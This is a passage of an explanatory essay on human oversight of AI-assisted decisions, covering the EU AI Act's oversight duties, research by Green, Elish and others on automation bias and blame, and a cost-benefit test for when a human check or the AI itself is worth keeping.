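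Seven pumps fail in the test, so she should switch. On 29 June, the finance director forwards three new AI-written scenarios about the supplier's future. She asks him which of them contains a fact that would change the choice. He can't name one, and she signs the next day. If he had found that the supplier was about to lose its factory, she should have reopened the decision, because the deadline is meant to end idle delay and important news can still override it.

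In her log, the buyer gives a 90% chance that fewer than 5.3% of the pumps will fail within a year. A year later 4% have failed, so the firm has saved about £40,000 before the cost of the test, and her score is 0.01. The firm adds this result to the record of her other forecasts instead of treating it as proof that she is a good buyer. Meanwhile, a junior buyer who will one day have her job compares suppliers without AI for one in ten purchases, chosen at random.

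Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole. The arithmetic shows why the laboratory test is worth buying, but it doesn't show that real managers would follow the rules under pressure.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help decide who gets public benefits. An AI-written forecast for a coffee machine would normally fall outside this category.

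Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 adds that organisations using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

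These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

It is unusual for a law to name a psychological bias, and doing so at least makes clear to designers that a button marked "override" isn't enough. But making people aware of a bias doesn't necessarily change what they do. A provider could add a warning about automation bias to the manual and a reminder to the screen, and the overseer might still approve everything. A stricter rule would require evidence from trials of how many deliberately wrong outputs overseers catch in the time they normally have. Requiring two people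 to confirm a decision has a similar weakness, since the second person adds little if she can see that the first has already approved.

### Does a required human check make things worse?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies. The policies expect people to correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably. Green also found that by promising this correction, they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial tools. An agency can answer any complaint about a bad risk score by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

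Green wants the agency to carry the burden of proof instead. It would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. This process would take time and could keep out a tool that is imperfect but better than the officials it would help.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can absorb the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots lost control. Accounts of the crash stressed the pilots' errors, although automation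 had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

Her argument also applies to the rule that makes senders answerable. A junior analyst who has to sign off AI-written reports he has no time to check is a crumple zone for the manager who set his deadlines. The same is true of a manager who has to approve five reports by noon.

One reply to Green is that people in the loop do more than correct errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price list other roles, such as giving reasons to the person affected, treating that person with dignity, and slowing the process down. They want lawmakers to specify which role the human is meant to fill, because someone who is good at explaining a refusal may be bad at spotting a statistical error. On this view, a benefits officer who rarely corrects the algorithm may still be worth having, provided nobody claims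 she protects against its mistakes.

Another reply is that oversight fails for reasons organisations can fix. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer needs the power to intervene, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to do the job, and the right intentions. Some judges and physicians have also improved on a machine's advice, although most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse by overruling it. So Green is probably too pessimistic about how well people can oversee machines, but right that nobody should assume they will do it well.

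Courts can also disregard a nominal human check. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under data-protection law if a lender relies heavily on the score.

Elish's argument allows for blaming some people who work with automation, as long as blame matches control. The executive who bought the tool and set the workload answers for those choices, and the analyst answers for the checks he had time to make. Somebody still has to answer to the people whom a system harms, and a person who can never be blamed has less reason to check.

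### When to remove the person, or the AI

A human check is worth having if:

harm from the errors it catches > harm from the good answers it spoils + cost of checking

Suppose an AI system places 1,000 routine stock orders and gets 950 right. A clerk has a few seconds to review each one. She corrects 10 of the 50 mistakes, but also changes 19 good orders into bad ones. The firm now has 59 bad orders instead of 50, and it also pays her salary. If all the mistakes are equally serious, the firm would do better to let the system order alone.

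If a few of the mistakes would be disastrous, the firm can send every order above £5,000 to a person who has time to examine it. The clerk could also stop approving orders and instead carefully audit a random 50 each week, with the authority to switch the system off. This gives her more control than clicking "approve" a thousand times, although she no longer decides on individual orders.

Full automation suits decisions like these because mistakes do little harm, and the firm notices them quickly and can reverse them. Nobody disputes the aim either, which is to keep enough milk in the shop. Full automation suits bail decisions much less well, even if an algorithm predicts reoffending better than a judge does. Somebody has to decide how much risk justifies detaining a person who may be harmless, and the defendant is entitled to reasons from someone who has considered the case.

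Using no AI is better when checking the output takes longer than doing the work. A lawyer who has to read every clause of a short contract anyway gains little from a summary she can't rely on. Using no AI is also better when mistakes would be serious and nobody has shown that the available people can catch them. A human signature then adds no protection, and Green's test would rule out using the tool until someone had evidence that the oversight worked.

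Some decisions need no more analysis. If the finance and sales directors disagree only about whether the firm should risk its bank credit, they should stop reading reports and talk to each other. The person responsible for the decision should then make it.
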